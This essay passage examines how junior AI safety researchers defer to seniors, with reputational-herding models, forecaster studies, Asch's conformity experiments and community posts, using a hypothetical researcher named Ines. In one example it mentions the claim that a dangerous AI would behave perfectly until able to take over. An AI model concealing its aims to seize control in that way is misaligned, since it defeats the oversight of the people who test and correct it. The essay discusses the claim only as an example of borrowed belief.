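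Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these discussions, objected that labelling was the wrong remedy for this case. He listed strategic mistakes by Yudkowsky that Dai had found obvious at the time, such as believing that a small team could win a race to build safe AI. Dai thought people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied these questions themselves instead of deferring. He also blamed Yudkowsky for writing so confidently and not explicitly resisting the deference, although Garfinkel remembered Yudkowsky often objecting to it.

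Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take a whole career, and that he couldn't have become an expert in all of them when he was starting out. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, and was asking how to limit the damage from the deference that would remain. Wei Dai's argument is stronger for senior people, who had years to examine the strategy they were following, but a label is more realistic for somebody in Ines's position.

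Benson-Tilsen collected practical suggestions in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). Like Lewis, he wanted people to share their own probability as well as the adjusted one. He also suggested that people who repeat an idea say where they got it, so that a listener who hears it from someone else can tell it is the same idea. Someone challenged on a borrowed claim can refer the challenger to the person it came from instead of inventing a defence. He thought deferring openly was respectable, though less so than solving the problem, and much better than deferring while pretending not to.

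None of these proposals included a test of whether labels improve estimates. They also depend on people knowing when they are deferring. The LessWrong user who may have written "inside view" didn't know, and Emrik found that his own impressions and his adjusted views became hard to tell apart over time.

### What deference costs and what it saves

Labels can stop people from counting an opinion twice, but Benson-Tilsen thought deference also did other damage. He had argued this in *Dangers of deference* (2022), while accepting that deferring often makes sense because other people know more about many things.

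A borrowed opinion comes without the reasoning that produced it. If Ines adopts her supervisor's estimate of 90 per cent and somebody then publishes a surprising experiment, she can't tell whether the number should go up or down. She also has less reason to look for new evidence if she plans to defer anyway, so her colleagues lose whatever she would have found. A group whose members all defer to the same people will neglect the same promising ideas. And if newcomers choose whom to follow by how many followers each person already has, the most followed people will keep gaining influence whether or not they are right.

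Ines may even copy a belief that her supervisor doesn't hold. Suppose he gives a speech in which he sounds more confident than he is, because he wants politicians to pay attention. Ines hears it, takes it as his real opinion and adopts it.

One commenter preferred to call deference "delegating", because it involves choosing whom to rely on and for what. He agreed that it has drawbacks but thought it was far more efficient than working everything out alone, and probably more accurate, as long as people delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. But for AI catastrophe, the closest thing to a mainstream estimate is probably the 5 per cent median from the 2024 survey of researchers, and most people who defer within the AI risk community don't defer to it.

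The commenter is clearly right about efficiency. If it takes three months to investigate a question properly, twenty researchers who each do it will spend five years in total. Four researchers will spend one year, and if their errors are independent, the average of their answers will have half the error of a single answer. Adding the other sixteen would reduce the error to a little over a fifth of a single answer's (1/√20 ≈ 0.22), but would take four more years that they could have spent on other questions.

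Another commenter thought researchers should be especially reluctant to defer on the topics they specialise in. Ines could then defer about pandemics, nuclear war and most of AI, and investigate for herself how AI systems acquire goals. The four people investigating any one question should not share their estimates until all of them have finished, because the first estimate reported could influence the other three, which would then no longer be independent.

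## How seniority changes the cost of disagreeing

Researchers who investigate a question separately still have to report their answers, and one of them may find that her estimate is far from everyone else's. Whether she reports it honestly depends partly on how senior she is.

### When it pays to speak

Someone with an unusual estimate gains by stating it if

h × V > q × L

Here h is the chance that her colleagues take the estimate seriously, V is what that would be worth to her, q is the chance that they judge her incompetent, and L is what she would lose if they did. The right-hand side is her status cost. Suppose Ines and Ruth, a senior colleague, both think that the team's estimate is far too high, and measure gains and losses in weeks of work they would give up. The numbers are invented:

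| | Chance of being heard | Value if heard | Chance of being judged incompetent | Loss if so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% | 20 weeks | 30% | 10 weeks | 2 < 3, so she stays silent |
| Ruth | 50% | 20 weeks | 5% | 40 weeks | 10 > 2, so she speaks |

Ruth speaks up even though she has four times as much to lose as Ines. When Ruth gives an unusual estimate, people assume she has a reason for it, whereas they assume Ines has missed something if she gives the same one. Ines would speak up if her chance of being heard rose above 15 per cent, or if her chance of looking incompetent fell below 20 per cent.

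Her silence can be sensible for her but bad for the team, because she would bear the whole status cost of speaking and get only a small part of the benefit. If taking her estimate seriously would save the team a total of 100 weeks, her speaking is worth 10 weeks to them on average, against a status cost of 3.

### Saying what a competent person would say

The chance of looking incompetent depends on how colleagues judge competence. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that company managers who care about their reputations in the job market may copy one another's investments and ignore good evidence of their own. Economists call this reputational herding. These managers copy others to look competent, unlike people in an information cascade, who do so because they want to make the right choice.

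Scharfstein and Stein's model has two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with useful evidence, or dumb, with evidence that is pure noise, and neither knows which he is. The job market judges them by their decisions and the eventual profits. Scharfstein and Stein thought the second manager would copy the first only if smart people tend to make the same mistakes, because disagreement then suggests that at least one of the two is dumb. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the second manager may copy the first even when everyone's mistakes are unrelated, except in a special case. In the simplest version of the model, that case is when success and failure are exactly equally likely at the start.

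A version with Ines shows why. Suppose half of all first-year researchers are good judges, whose evidence about AI risk is right nine times in ten, and the other half do no better than a coin. Nobody knows which kind Ines is, so her evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The group thinks it 80 per cent likely that the danger is high, and her evidence points to "low":

Chance that the danger is high, given her evidence: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

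Suppose also that her colleagues take her answer at face value and that the truth eventually comes out. If she was right, they will think it 64 per cent likely that she is a good judge (0.45 / 0.7). If she was wrong, they will think it 17 per cent likely (0.05 / 0.3). Her expected reputation is then:

If she says "high": 0.63 × 64% + 0.37 × 17% = 47%

If she says "low": 0.37 × 64% + 0.63 × 17% = 34%

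The researcher does better by saying "high", even though her evidence pointed to a low estimate. Colleagues who understand this will learn nothing about her evidence from her answer.

In *Information aggregation in debate* (2001), Ottaviani and Sørensen derived a general rule for models of this kind. If a speaker's evidence is right with probability r, she can credibly report it only while the group's belief is between 1 − r and r. For Ines, that means between 30 and 70 per cent. A veteran whose evidence is right nine times in ten can contradict any group that is less than 90 per cent sure. Seniors can therefore disagree in meetings where juniors can't, even if everyone treats juniors kindly.

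People who forecast a date or a quantity can shade it by any amount, as Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. Suppose Ines's group expects AI to be able to do a certain job by 2030, her own evidence points to 2050, and she gives the two equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2040. Colleagues who know how she weighs the two can work out that her evidence pointed to 2050. But she thinks 2040 is the best guess, so she expects 2050 to turn out ten years too late. If she says 2035 instead, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 2040, and she will probably look like a better judge than she is. Once colleagues realise that people do this, they stop trusting the exact date, and she can convey at most that her evidence points to later than 2030.

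Marinovic and colleagues also describe an incentive to exaggerate. When the most accurate forecaster gets nearly all the attention, forecasters gain little from being right along with fifty others, so they move away from the crowd in the hope of winning alone. Whether their forecasts end up too cautious or too extreme depends on whether the incentive to conform or the incentive to exaggerate is stronger, and forecasters report honestly only if the two balance.

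### Why extinction is a hard case

Unlike Ines's forecast about the job in 2040, an estimate of extinction can't be checked by her colleagues in time to help her reputation. If AI kills everyone, no one will survive to credit the people who said 90 per cent. If 2030 passes safely, someone who said 10 per cent by 2050 and someone who said 90 per cent can both still claim to be right. So her peers have to judge the estimate by their own opinions.

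The earlier example can be changed so that her colleagues never learn whether the danger was high. If the danger is 80 per cent likely to be high, a good judge's evidence will point to "high" 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a bad judge's 50 per cent of the time. Her colleagues will therefore think she is 60 per cent likely to be a good judge if she says "high" (0.74 / 1.24), and 34 per cent likely if she says "low" (0.26 / 0.76). The table compares this with the case in which they do learn the truth, for two levels of group belief. In every case, her own evidence points to "low".

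| Group's belief that the danger is high | Her answer | Expected reputation if the truth comes out | Reputation if it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | "high" | 47% | 60% |
| 80% | "low" | 34% | 34% |
| 60% | "high" | 35% | 54% |
| 60% | "low" | 46% | 46% |

In a group that leans only slightly towards "high", a researcher who privately thinks "low" will say so if she expects the outcome to become known, because an answer of "high" would probably be proved wrong. If the outcome will never be known, she can't be proved wrong, so agreeing with the majority is better for her reputation, however small that majority is. This calculation overstates the pressure to agree, since it assumes that she cares only about her reputation and that her colleagues judge only her answer. If they also read her reasons, she can look competent while disagreeing with them.

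Researchers can build a reputation on nearer-term questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. That helps them if their colleagues treat accuracy on those questions as a sign of good judgment about extinction, but the colleagues may not.

### Bold analysts and bold economists

The best evidence on how seniority affects the risk of disagreeing comes from finance, where researchers can check forecasts against outcomes and see who loses a job. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared experienced and inexperienced security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after Hong and colleagues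 controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised their forecasts more often.

Hong and colleagues found that juniors risked losing their jobs for standing out as well as for being inaccurate. This matters for Ines because it means that being good at forecasting could not fully protect juniors who made bold forecasts.

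Other studies also found more caution among junior people. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, used data from 1992 to 1994 and found that younger managers' jobs depended more on their performance. These managers also took less unsystematic risk, which comes from betting on particular companies or sectors instead of the whole market. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, had been more accurate in the past, or worked for a larger brokerage. If employers dismiss bold juniors, those who stay long enough to become veterans should be mostly cautious, so the veterans' boldness probably developed later.

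Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found the same tendency among economists, whose forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they got older and more established. He studied the forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that *Business Week* published at the end of each year. According to *The Numbers Game* (1996), in the University of Chicago Magazine, the sample covered 118 economists and 15 computer models from 1971 to 1992. With every ten years of experience, forecasts of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, a noticeable amount when growth is often only 2 or 3 per cent.

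Age probably wasn't the cause, though. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. The big change came among 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves, which Lamont attributes to owners wanting the publicity that radical forecasts bring. Mitchell and Pearce, who studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists, also found signs that independent forecasters are more radical than those at financial institutions. Ruth's fifteen years may therefore matter less than whether someone can fire her.

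A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), contradicted Lamont's results using the bank's own survey. The paper attributes the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work. One obvious difference is that the bank doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so nobody can win clients with a startling forecast. If that is why the results differ, they support Lamont's view that forecasters were managing their reputations, but not the idea that people simply grow bolder with age.

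Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, offer a different explanation for senior boldness. In their model, managers with no private knowledge of their own ability herd, while those who know enough about it "anti-herd", meaning they contradict others more than the evidence justifies. A veteran who knows she is good gains little by agreeing, because a mediocre colleague could have copied the same answer.

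The idea that boldness comes from knowing one's ability fits the cautious juniors in Hong and colleagues' study and the radical, inaccurate veterans in Lamont's, but other findings in both studies conflict with it. If it were right, a junior with good grounds for confidence should also gain by standing out. Yet the inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for doing so, even when they were no less accurate. Lamont's economists who stayed with one employer had years to learn how good they were, but their boldness hardly changed. Lamont's evidence favours independence from an employer over self-knowledge as the explanation, although only 11 of the economists founded firms.

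Nobody has comparable data on AI safety. In *"Prestige Tax"*, James-Hartree (2026) asked junior researchers at AI safety organisations to complete a four-minute survey about what they keep to themselves and why, but had no results to report. The paper cited a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin in which 85 per cent of employees had withheld something important from their supervisors. Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 people and counted anyone who had felt unable to raise a concern even once, so their figure is a poor guide to how often junior researchers in AI safety keep quiet.

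### Credit and allies

In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander explained why a group might tolerate disagreement from an established member that it would punish in a newcomer. Members earn what he called idiosyncrasy credits by being competent and doing what the group expects, and they can later spend these credits on behaviour that departs from those expectations. In an experiment two years later, Hollander planted somebody in each group who was good at its task but broke its rules of procedure. Groups took the planted member's advice more readily if he had followed the rules for a while before breaking them.

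For Ines this means agreeing with her colleagues on other matters, and doing visibly good work, before she tells them that their estimate is too high. The advice is realistic, but following it delays her evidence by years. By then she may also have changed her mind for the wrong reasons, since someone who repeats the group's number for long enough may come to believe it. People who earn their standing elsewhere don't have to wait. Hinton entered the debate about AI risk after half a century of work on neural networks, so he could disagree with almost anyone from the start.

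Ines could also wait for someone else to disagree first. In the experiments that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), a volunteer said which of three lines matched a fourth after several people working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. Volunteers went along with the group in about 37 per cent of these judgments, though people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, volunteers went along with the group only about a quarter as often. They were also much more independent when that person gave a worse answer than the majority. Someone who wants to say 10 per cent in a room where most people say 90 might therefore find it easier if a colleague says 50, or even 1.

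Senior people who disagree in public can also lower the status cost of disagreeing for juniors. When Christiano published his list of disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022, anyone who doubted that a sudden takeover was likely could cite him. If his list had cut Ines's chance of looking incompetent from 30 per cent to 15, her status cost would have fallen from 3 weeks to 1.5, and speaking up would have been worthwhile for her. Christiano had no way of knowing how many people he had helped like this. A senior researcher who considers only the effect on his own reputation will ignore this benefit to others and disagree in public too rarely.

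People who disagree with a majority can lose their allies. Asch had some allies switch to the majority halfway through, and the volunteers' errors rose almost to the level seen without an ally. Something similar may have happened to people who relied on Christiano's more moderate figures from 2023, now that he is more alarmed. He changed his estimate because of what he thought the evidence showed, but junior people who had cited him for support still need to find another ally.

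Asch's volunteers compared the lengths of lines, a task with obviously right answers, among strangers they never had to see again. An ally may help a dissenter less when nobody can see the right answer and the majority decides who gets the next project. But an ally on AI risk can offer arguments, which Asch's allies didn't.

### The same number in different rooms

An estimate of 30 per cent is low in a group where most people say 90, but high among AI researchers in general. In a group that is 80 per cent sure the danger is low, saying it is high would hurt Ines's reputation as much as saying it is low would among pessimists.

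Groups can penalize disagreement for different reasons. Committed pessimists may conclude that someone who gives a low estimate hasn't understood the arguments. Members of a university department may suspect someone who gives a high estimate of taking science fiction seriously. On a company's product team, a high estimate also implies that the speaker's colleagues are doing dangerous work, so they may think her disloyal as well as mistaken, and excellent technical work won't make her seem more loyal.

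*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that, among equally accurate financial analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move on to better jobs. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. These findings apply to AI companies only by analogy, but the incentive is similar, since an employer that sells a product benefits when its experts sound confident about it.

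By 2026, employees of AI companies could state a high estimate more freely. An Anthropic employee who says 15 per cent, for example, is agreeing with Amodei, the head of the company. A colleague who said 0.1 per cent might now have to justify the figure more. Norms differ at other companies, and expectations can change quickly after a resignation or an accident.

People who fit their estimates to their audience also make each group look more united than it is. Suppose a department and an institute each have a hundred researchers, thirty of whom privately disagree with the local view. If all thirty in each group keep quiet, a visitor will find a hundred optimists and a hundred pessimists. The sixty dissenters could tell him that both groups contain doubters, but they have the most reason not to. What Ines writes online reaches both groups, so any estimate she gives there will look wrong to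 somebody who might hire her.

### Letting juniors speak first

If Ines had spoken before her supervisor at the team meeting, she couldn't have copied him. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Information aggregation in debate* traces this speaking order back to the Talmud, which has lesser judges give their opinions first in capital cases. The paper also mentions that US Supreme Court justices used to discuss a case in order of seniority but vote in the opposite order, largely to protect newer members from pressure.

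Speaking first helps when people start out undecided and the order runs from less to more reliable. But juniors who agree with each other can silence somebody more senior. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, the evidence of four people has odds of being right of 5 to 3, 9 to 5, 25 to 9 and 5 to 1, which is about 63, 64, 74 and 83 per cent. Suppose the first three have evidence for "high", and the most reliable has evidence for "low":

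All the evidence together: 5/3 × 9/5 × 25/9 × 1/5 = 5/3, so "high" is the better answer

When people speak in strict order of seniority, the first two say "high", which puts the odds in favor of "high" at 5/3 × 9/5 = 3. The third person's evidence can change the odds only by a factor of 25/9, or about 2.8, so he would say "high" whatever his evidence was, and listeners learn nothing from his answer. The fourth says "low", the odds fall to 3/5, and the group wrongly picks "low". If the third person speaks last instead, the odds are 3/5 when his turn comes. His answer now depends on his evidence, so when he says "high", listeners can raise the odds to 3/5 × 25/9 = 5/3, and the group picks the right answer.

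With five people of nearly equal ability, no speaking order is sure to bring out all the relevant evidence, because once the first two agree, the other three will copy them. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that simultaneous answers avoid this if the group starts out undecided. Ines's team could do the same by having everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks.

Neither method does much for a group that already leans heavily one way. If Ines's team is 80 per cent sure that the danger is high, she will say "high" whether she speaks first or writes her answer on a card with her name on it. It would be better for Ruth to start. If her evidence is right four times in five and she says "low", the group's belief falls to 50 per cent, and Ines no longer has a reason to hide what she found. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that such a group might have a few people speak openly until opinion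 is close to even, and then collect everyone else's answers simultaneously. A thesis on the same question, *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, also finds that having the senior expert speak first usually works better in its model of two experts, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better still.

Having junior people speak first has other drawbacks. The least experienced people have to commit themselves before they know what the others think, when they are most likely to say something foolish. They also can't improve their answers by hearing a senior colleague's reasons first. And speaking first doesn't remove the influence of estimates they have already read. Ines knew her supervisor's estimate before the meeting began, and nearly everyone in the field knows Yudkowsky's.

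### Hiding the names

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AI risk online with a group of invited people, and MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The transcript gave his name but called the others "Anonymous" by default, so they could object to his pessimism without readers holding it against them. They presumably weren't anonymous to one another, so this didn't protect them from Yudkowsky or anyone else in the conversation.

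Anonymity lowers the chance of being heard as well as the risk of looking incompetent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ines posts her estimate without her name. There is a 3 per cent chance that anyone takes it seriously, and a 1 per cent chance that a colleague recognises her and thinks less of her:

0.03 × 20 = 0.6 weeks > 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 weeks

Speaking is now worthwhile, but she is less than a third as likely to influence anyone as she would be under her own name.

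Readers also lose information when a junior objector is anonymous. They can't check her track record or ask her a year later whether she has changed her mind. When every objector has the same label, they can't tell whether three objections came from three people or from one. The objector earns no credit if she turns out to be right, and other juniors can't point to her as an ally. If only the famous participant is named, readers may also remember his arguments as his and forget that anybody answered them.

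Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with named ones to test whether people distort their forecasts. Ines's team could do the same by collecting estimates at a meeting and again by secret ballot. If the average is 70 per cent at the meeting and 40 per cent in the ballot, people are distorting their answers. The test doesn't reveal who is doing so, although in a team of four, people may recognise one another's numbers.

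The psychologist Irving Janis, who wrote about disastrous decisions by American presidents' advisers, suggested several ways to stop groups from suppressing dissent. One was for advisers to report directly to the leader in private. That removes pressure from colleagues, but it would do little for Ines, who is mainly worried about the leader.

### Leaders who ask for disagreement

A supervisor could lower the cost of disagreeing. Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson studied this in *Making It Safe* (2006), using a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 newborn intensive care units. They called leaders inclusive if their words and actions invited and showed appreciation for others' contributions. Higher-status professions, such as doctors, generally felt safer speaking up than lower-status ones, such as respiratory therapists. Where leaders were more inclusive, status made less difference to how safe people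 felt. People who felt safer also took more part in improving how their unit worked.

The survey can't prove that the leaders caused this, since people may find it easier to be inclusive in a unit that already gets on well. Intensive care also gives faster feedback than AI risk does. A therapist who spots a wrong ventilator setting may be proved right within minutes, while Ines may never be. James-Hartree, citing organisational research in general terms, claimed that messages such as "our doors are always open" do little to overcome differences in prestige. Nembhard and Edmondson's result is compatible with this claim, because they counted what leaders did as well as what they said. Ines will learn more from what happens to the next person who disagrees than from a message of that kind.

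A supervisor who asks for disagreement but resists it may not hear what his staff think. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2003) describes decision makers who like to show their independence by going against advice. Even advisers who care only about getting the right result expect this and distort their recommendations to compensate. If Ines thinks her supervisor will insist on 90 per cent whenever someone says 10, she might say 40 in the hope of moving him a little. He will then believe that 40 is her honest estimate.

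Inviting dissent takes time, because most of the unusual estimates beginners give will be wrong and somebody has to explain why. Ines's supervisor could limit the time this takes by asking each junior for one disagreement and the evidence behind it, then replying in writing. The others would have little reason to believe that he welcomed dissent until he had, at least once, given an interesting project to somebody who had disagreed with him.

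## What the expectation to have an inside view does to junior researchers

Ines can only disagree with her supervisor if she has a view of her own, and people in AI safety expect her to have one. They think a serious researcher should be able to explain why AI is dangerous, and why her project helps, without relying on anybody's authority. This expectation encourages some people to speak up, but it leads others to hide that they are deferring.

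In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris recalled that most members of Stanford's effective altruism group in 2015 were sceptical by default of what the movement's organisations thought. They disagreed so much about which causes mattered that they couldn't all be right. By 2020 student groups seemed to him less sceptical, largely because the movement presented itself more consistently. He wanted researchers to be able to trace a complete argument from their daily work to a better outcome for the world. He had once asked an AI safety researcher how the best possible result of their project would make powerful AI easier to align, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

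Neel Nanda writes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that when he was getting into the field, people told him to "form an inside view about AI Safety" instead of working on something because smarter people cared about it. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* noticed a similar undercurrent, a feeling that really smart people should have their own considered views on everything important, and pointed out that nobody has time to form them all.

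The effective altruism (EA) community may not defer more than other groups. Kokotajlo, replying to Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), thought effective altruists were mostly more open about deferring than the graduate and law students he had known. Those students would just say "I think X", while effective altruists expected one another to give reasons and accepted someone else's opinion as a legitimate reason. Another commenter answered that the community still defers a lot by the standards it claims to follow.

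Short fellowships rarely give newcomers time to meet those standards. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* draws on a researcher's one-to-one conversations with about 75 fellows from five programmes (ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal). The programmes last 8 to 12 weeks, and most pair each fellow with a mentor who has a research agenda and usually wants the fellow to work on it. Fellows also need a finished paper or report to show employers. Saying that they now understand when alignment is difficult is much less likely to get them a job, though the researcher thought good employers would value this. These are one person's impressions, mostly of people working on AI governance.

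### Permission to disagree

In a group that values independent views, disagreeing can show that a junior researcher has thought about the problem. Nanda said that realising he had permission to disagree with "really cool and high-status people" was a big change for him. He reasoned that the smart people he met contradicted one another, so he had to disagree with some of them whatever he believed. He also advised asking any question that came to mind. He roughly guessed that the senior person is right 90 per cent of the time, in which case you learn something, and has missed something the other 10 per cent.

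If Ines asked her supervisor twenty such questions, she could expect to find two mistakes and be wrong the other eighteen times. On a team that considers this a good result, being wrong doesn't make her look incompetent. A supervisor who visibly welcomes questions might lower the risk of looking incompetent from 30 per cent to below 20, the point at which she would have spoken up in the earlier example.

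A junior researcher can lower the risk of questioning her supervisor's view by summarising it in her own words and asking what she has missed, which is Nanda's favourite technique. A summary doesn't sound like a challenge, and if she has misunderstood, he can easily correct her. Once she can reproduce his reasoning, she can see where she disagrees with it.

Nanda also thought that an inside view makes people better researchers, even if it is probably wrong. He imagined ten good researchers who all believe different things. Somebody with no reason to prefer one of them should think each is 10 per cent likely to be right, but will get more done by choosing one at random and adopting that person's view completely. Suppose she has ten years, and that work on the right idea produces results in proportion to the square of the time spent on it, because each finding helps with the next:

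One year on each idea: 1² = 1 unit

Ten years on one idea: 10% × 10² = 10 units on average

The second plan is better on average, although it produces nothing nine times in ten. A researcher who follows it will spend ten years working as if the idea were true. Colleagues who see only her commitment may think she considers the idea far more than 10 per cent likely.

### Waiting to deserve an opinion

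Nanda first took the advice to mean that he had to work out for certain, alone and before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help. He felt that working on something because smart people endorsed it was bad and low-status. The pressure made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field.

Three internships helped Nanda, and so did a researcher at OpenAI who said he had started without clear inside views and formed them gradually. After joining Anthropic to study how neural networks work internally, Nanda still found large gaps in his understanding where he was confused or deferring, but they no longer bothered him. He pointed out that a doctorate takes several years to give somebody an inside view of one narrow subject, and that whether AGI threatens humanity's existence is a harder question than most thesis topics. If Ines thinks she needs a complete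 model before she may express a doubt, she will be silent for years, though she probably won't require one before agreeing with her supervisor.

People with expertise in a related subject may not feel entitled to an opinion either. Ada, a data scientist in Finland, described her own case in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She had a master's degree in machine learning and several years of paid work in it, but she told her local effective altruism group that she didn't know enough about AI risk to have an opinion, and told herself that she wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway. Other members of the group also said they weren't qualified to judge. One of them had become less worried because Ada knew about AI and seemed unworried, although she had not yet formed a view.

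Ada then read two well-known books on AI risk and took an online course. In discussions she began to speak in a mode she called "me but AI safety compatible", in which she used the right slang, cited what she had read and talked about what "we" should work on. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. Good arguments changed only the views she expressed in this mode, and she found it hard to tell what she really thought. She also avoided asking too many critical questions because she feared insulting people who believed in the danger. Ada had met few AI safety professionals, so her account shows how this can happen but not how often it happens to junior researchers.

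The fellows seem to have felt something similar. The researcher who talked to them thought a large fraction couldn't explain, step by step, even one way AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Admitting this to another member of an elite programme is uncomfortable, so the most confused people are the least likely to do it. The same embarrassment may be one reason so many respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey claimed to have inside views.

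The researcher wanted fellows to treat deep confusion as a sign that they had examined their assumptions. This would make it easier to admit ignorance, but if interviewers start rewarding candidates who say they are deeply confused, candidates will learn to say so whether or not they are.

### From a mentor's remark to a job interview

Suppose Ines's supervisor remarks over lunch that the first really dangerous AI will behave perfectly until it can take over, so experiments on weaker systems will give no warning. Ines finds this plausible and writes it down. Two months later she uses the claim to open a project proposal. She leaves out his name because "my supervisor thinks so" would look weak. By spring she has defended the proposal three times and remembers the claim as something she worked out herself.

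She then applies for a permanent job at another institute. Her interviewer, who once shared an office with her supervisor, asks how she expects AI to go wrong. She repeats the claim. The interviewer has believed it for years, so he notes that she has excellent judgment and thinks for herself. After hiring her, he tells her supervisor that good candidates keep independently reaching the same conclusion as the two of them, and the supervisor becomes a little more confident in it.

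This is hidden deference, in which somebody adopts another person's view without the people around her knowing. Because they don't know, it is hard to correct. It was reasonable for the interviewer to value Ines's agreement, because if he is probably right about AI, somebody who reaches the same conclusion by herself probably has good judgment. But valuing agreement gives candidates a reason to present borrowed views as their own.

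The model from the discussion of seniority shows how large the reward could be. As before, half the candidates are good judges, and the interviewer is 80 per cent sure that the danger is high but will never learn the truth. Suppose also that good and bad judges are equally likely to defer openly:

| What Ines tells the interviewer | His belief that she is a good judge |
|---|---|
| "The danger is high, and I worked that out myself" | 60% |
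| "The danger is high, because my supervisor thinks so" | 50% |
| "The danger is low, and I worked that out myself" | 34% |

Admitting that she deferred leaves his opinion of her where it started. If her own evidence pointed to "low", her best answer is still to say "high" and claim it as her own. An interviewer who knows that candidates do this should be less impressed. Suppose half the candidates whose evidence points to "low" give the first answer anyway:

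Good judges who give it: 74% + half of 26% = 87%

Other candidates who give it: 50% + half of 50% = 75%

Chance that a candidate who gives it is a good judge: 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.75) = 54%

If they all gave it, the figure would be 50 per cent and he would learn nothing from the answer. Disagreement would still count against a candidate, so she would have no reason to be honest even with an interviewer who understands the problem. He would do better to ask where she got the argument, which part she trusts least and what would change her mind, and to give her credit for straightforward answers.

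Ines may also have misunderstood what kind of agreement her supervisor wanted. People follow a boss's plan partly because a team can't do much if each member follows a different one. He may have wanted the team to work on the assumption that there will be no warning, without needing anyone to believe it. Ines could easily have mistaken his assumption for a conclusion, especially since he probably knows more than she does.

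Leaders who are uncomfortable asking for obedience may make this worse by trying to persuade everyone that the plan is right. A supervisor could instead say, "I'd like you to work on this even if you doubt it." Ines could answer that she will, but that another project looks better to her. The supervisor would then get the work done and still learn what she thinks.

### Are most researchers acting?

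John Wentworth (2023), a researcher who writes on LessWrong, thinks most people in most fields are pretending to be experts. In *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, he compares their work to live-action role-play, a game in which people dress up and act out characters. He thinks impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud among competent colleagues, is mostly accurate, though people usually treat it as a misperception.

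He gave Bengio as an example of someone who does know what he is doing, because Bengio can look at a research proposal and tell which obstacle it will run into. The median person in machine learning installs some software, adjusts it and sees what happens. Bengio's model of the field doesn't have to be right to be useful. Wentworth imagined two people bumping into things in a dark room. One remembers each spot where she hit something, while the other guesses that there is a wall and feels along it. The second may be wrong about where the wall goes, but she learns more from each bump.

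People can succeed without such a model if they get quick feedback on what works. Wentworth's grandfather did well as an estate agent without ever asking why customers chose him. Most of them knew him from town politics, and when he withdrew from politics in old age, his business slowed and he didn't know why. Researchers who estimate the risk of extinction get worse feedback than he did.

Wentworth thought the worst part was that people have to pretend to understand, because somebody who is already supposed to understand gets little time to learn. He advised people who feel like impostors to say openly that they are still building their models and to treat learning as their main job.

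Wentworth was writing about machine learning and other professions, not specifically about juniors in AI safety, and commenters doubted some of what he said about machine learning. When one asked for the observations behind it, he answered that it was an overall impression from years of reading course outlines, papers and CVs and talking to people. He was looking for explanations that can be tested in several ways, whether or not they turn out to be correct. For example, if a neural network isn't training well, someone who says it is stuck can test this in basically one way, by restarting from somewhere else. Someone who says it is creeping along the bottom of a long, narrow valley can make several measurements, which should all agree if the explanation is right.

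Thomas Kwa, another commenter, guessed that well over 5 per cent of the papers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had deep models behind them. Wentworth agreed and suggested 10 to 20 per cent, noting that his claim was only about the median person. Kwa also argued that many researchers have models but sensibly trust experiments more, citing a training method with a careful mathematical justification that had lost out to a rougher one. Wentworth replied that to invent either method, somebody still had to realise that overly large updates were the problem. Tao Lin objected that the median depends on whom you count, and thought most researchers at companies like OpenAI understood deep learning about as well as Bengio did.

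Louis Jaburi raised a stronger objection to the claim about impostor syndrome. He said not knowing something doesn't bother him, but comparing himself with people who know much more does. If that is typical, Ines could feel like a fraud because she works among experts, however well she understands her own project. The feeling would then be poor evidence that she lacks a model.

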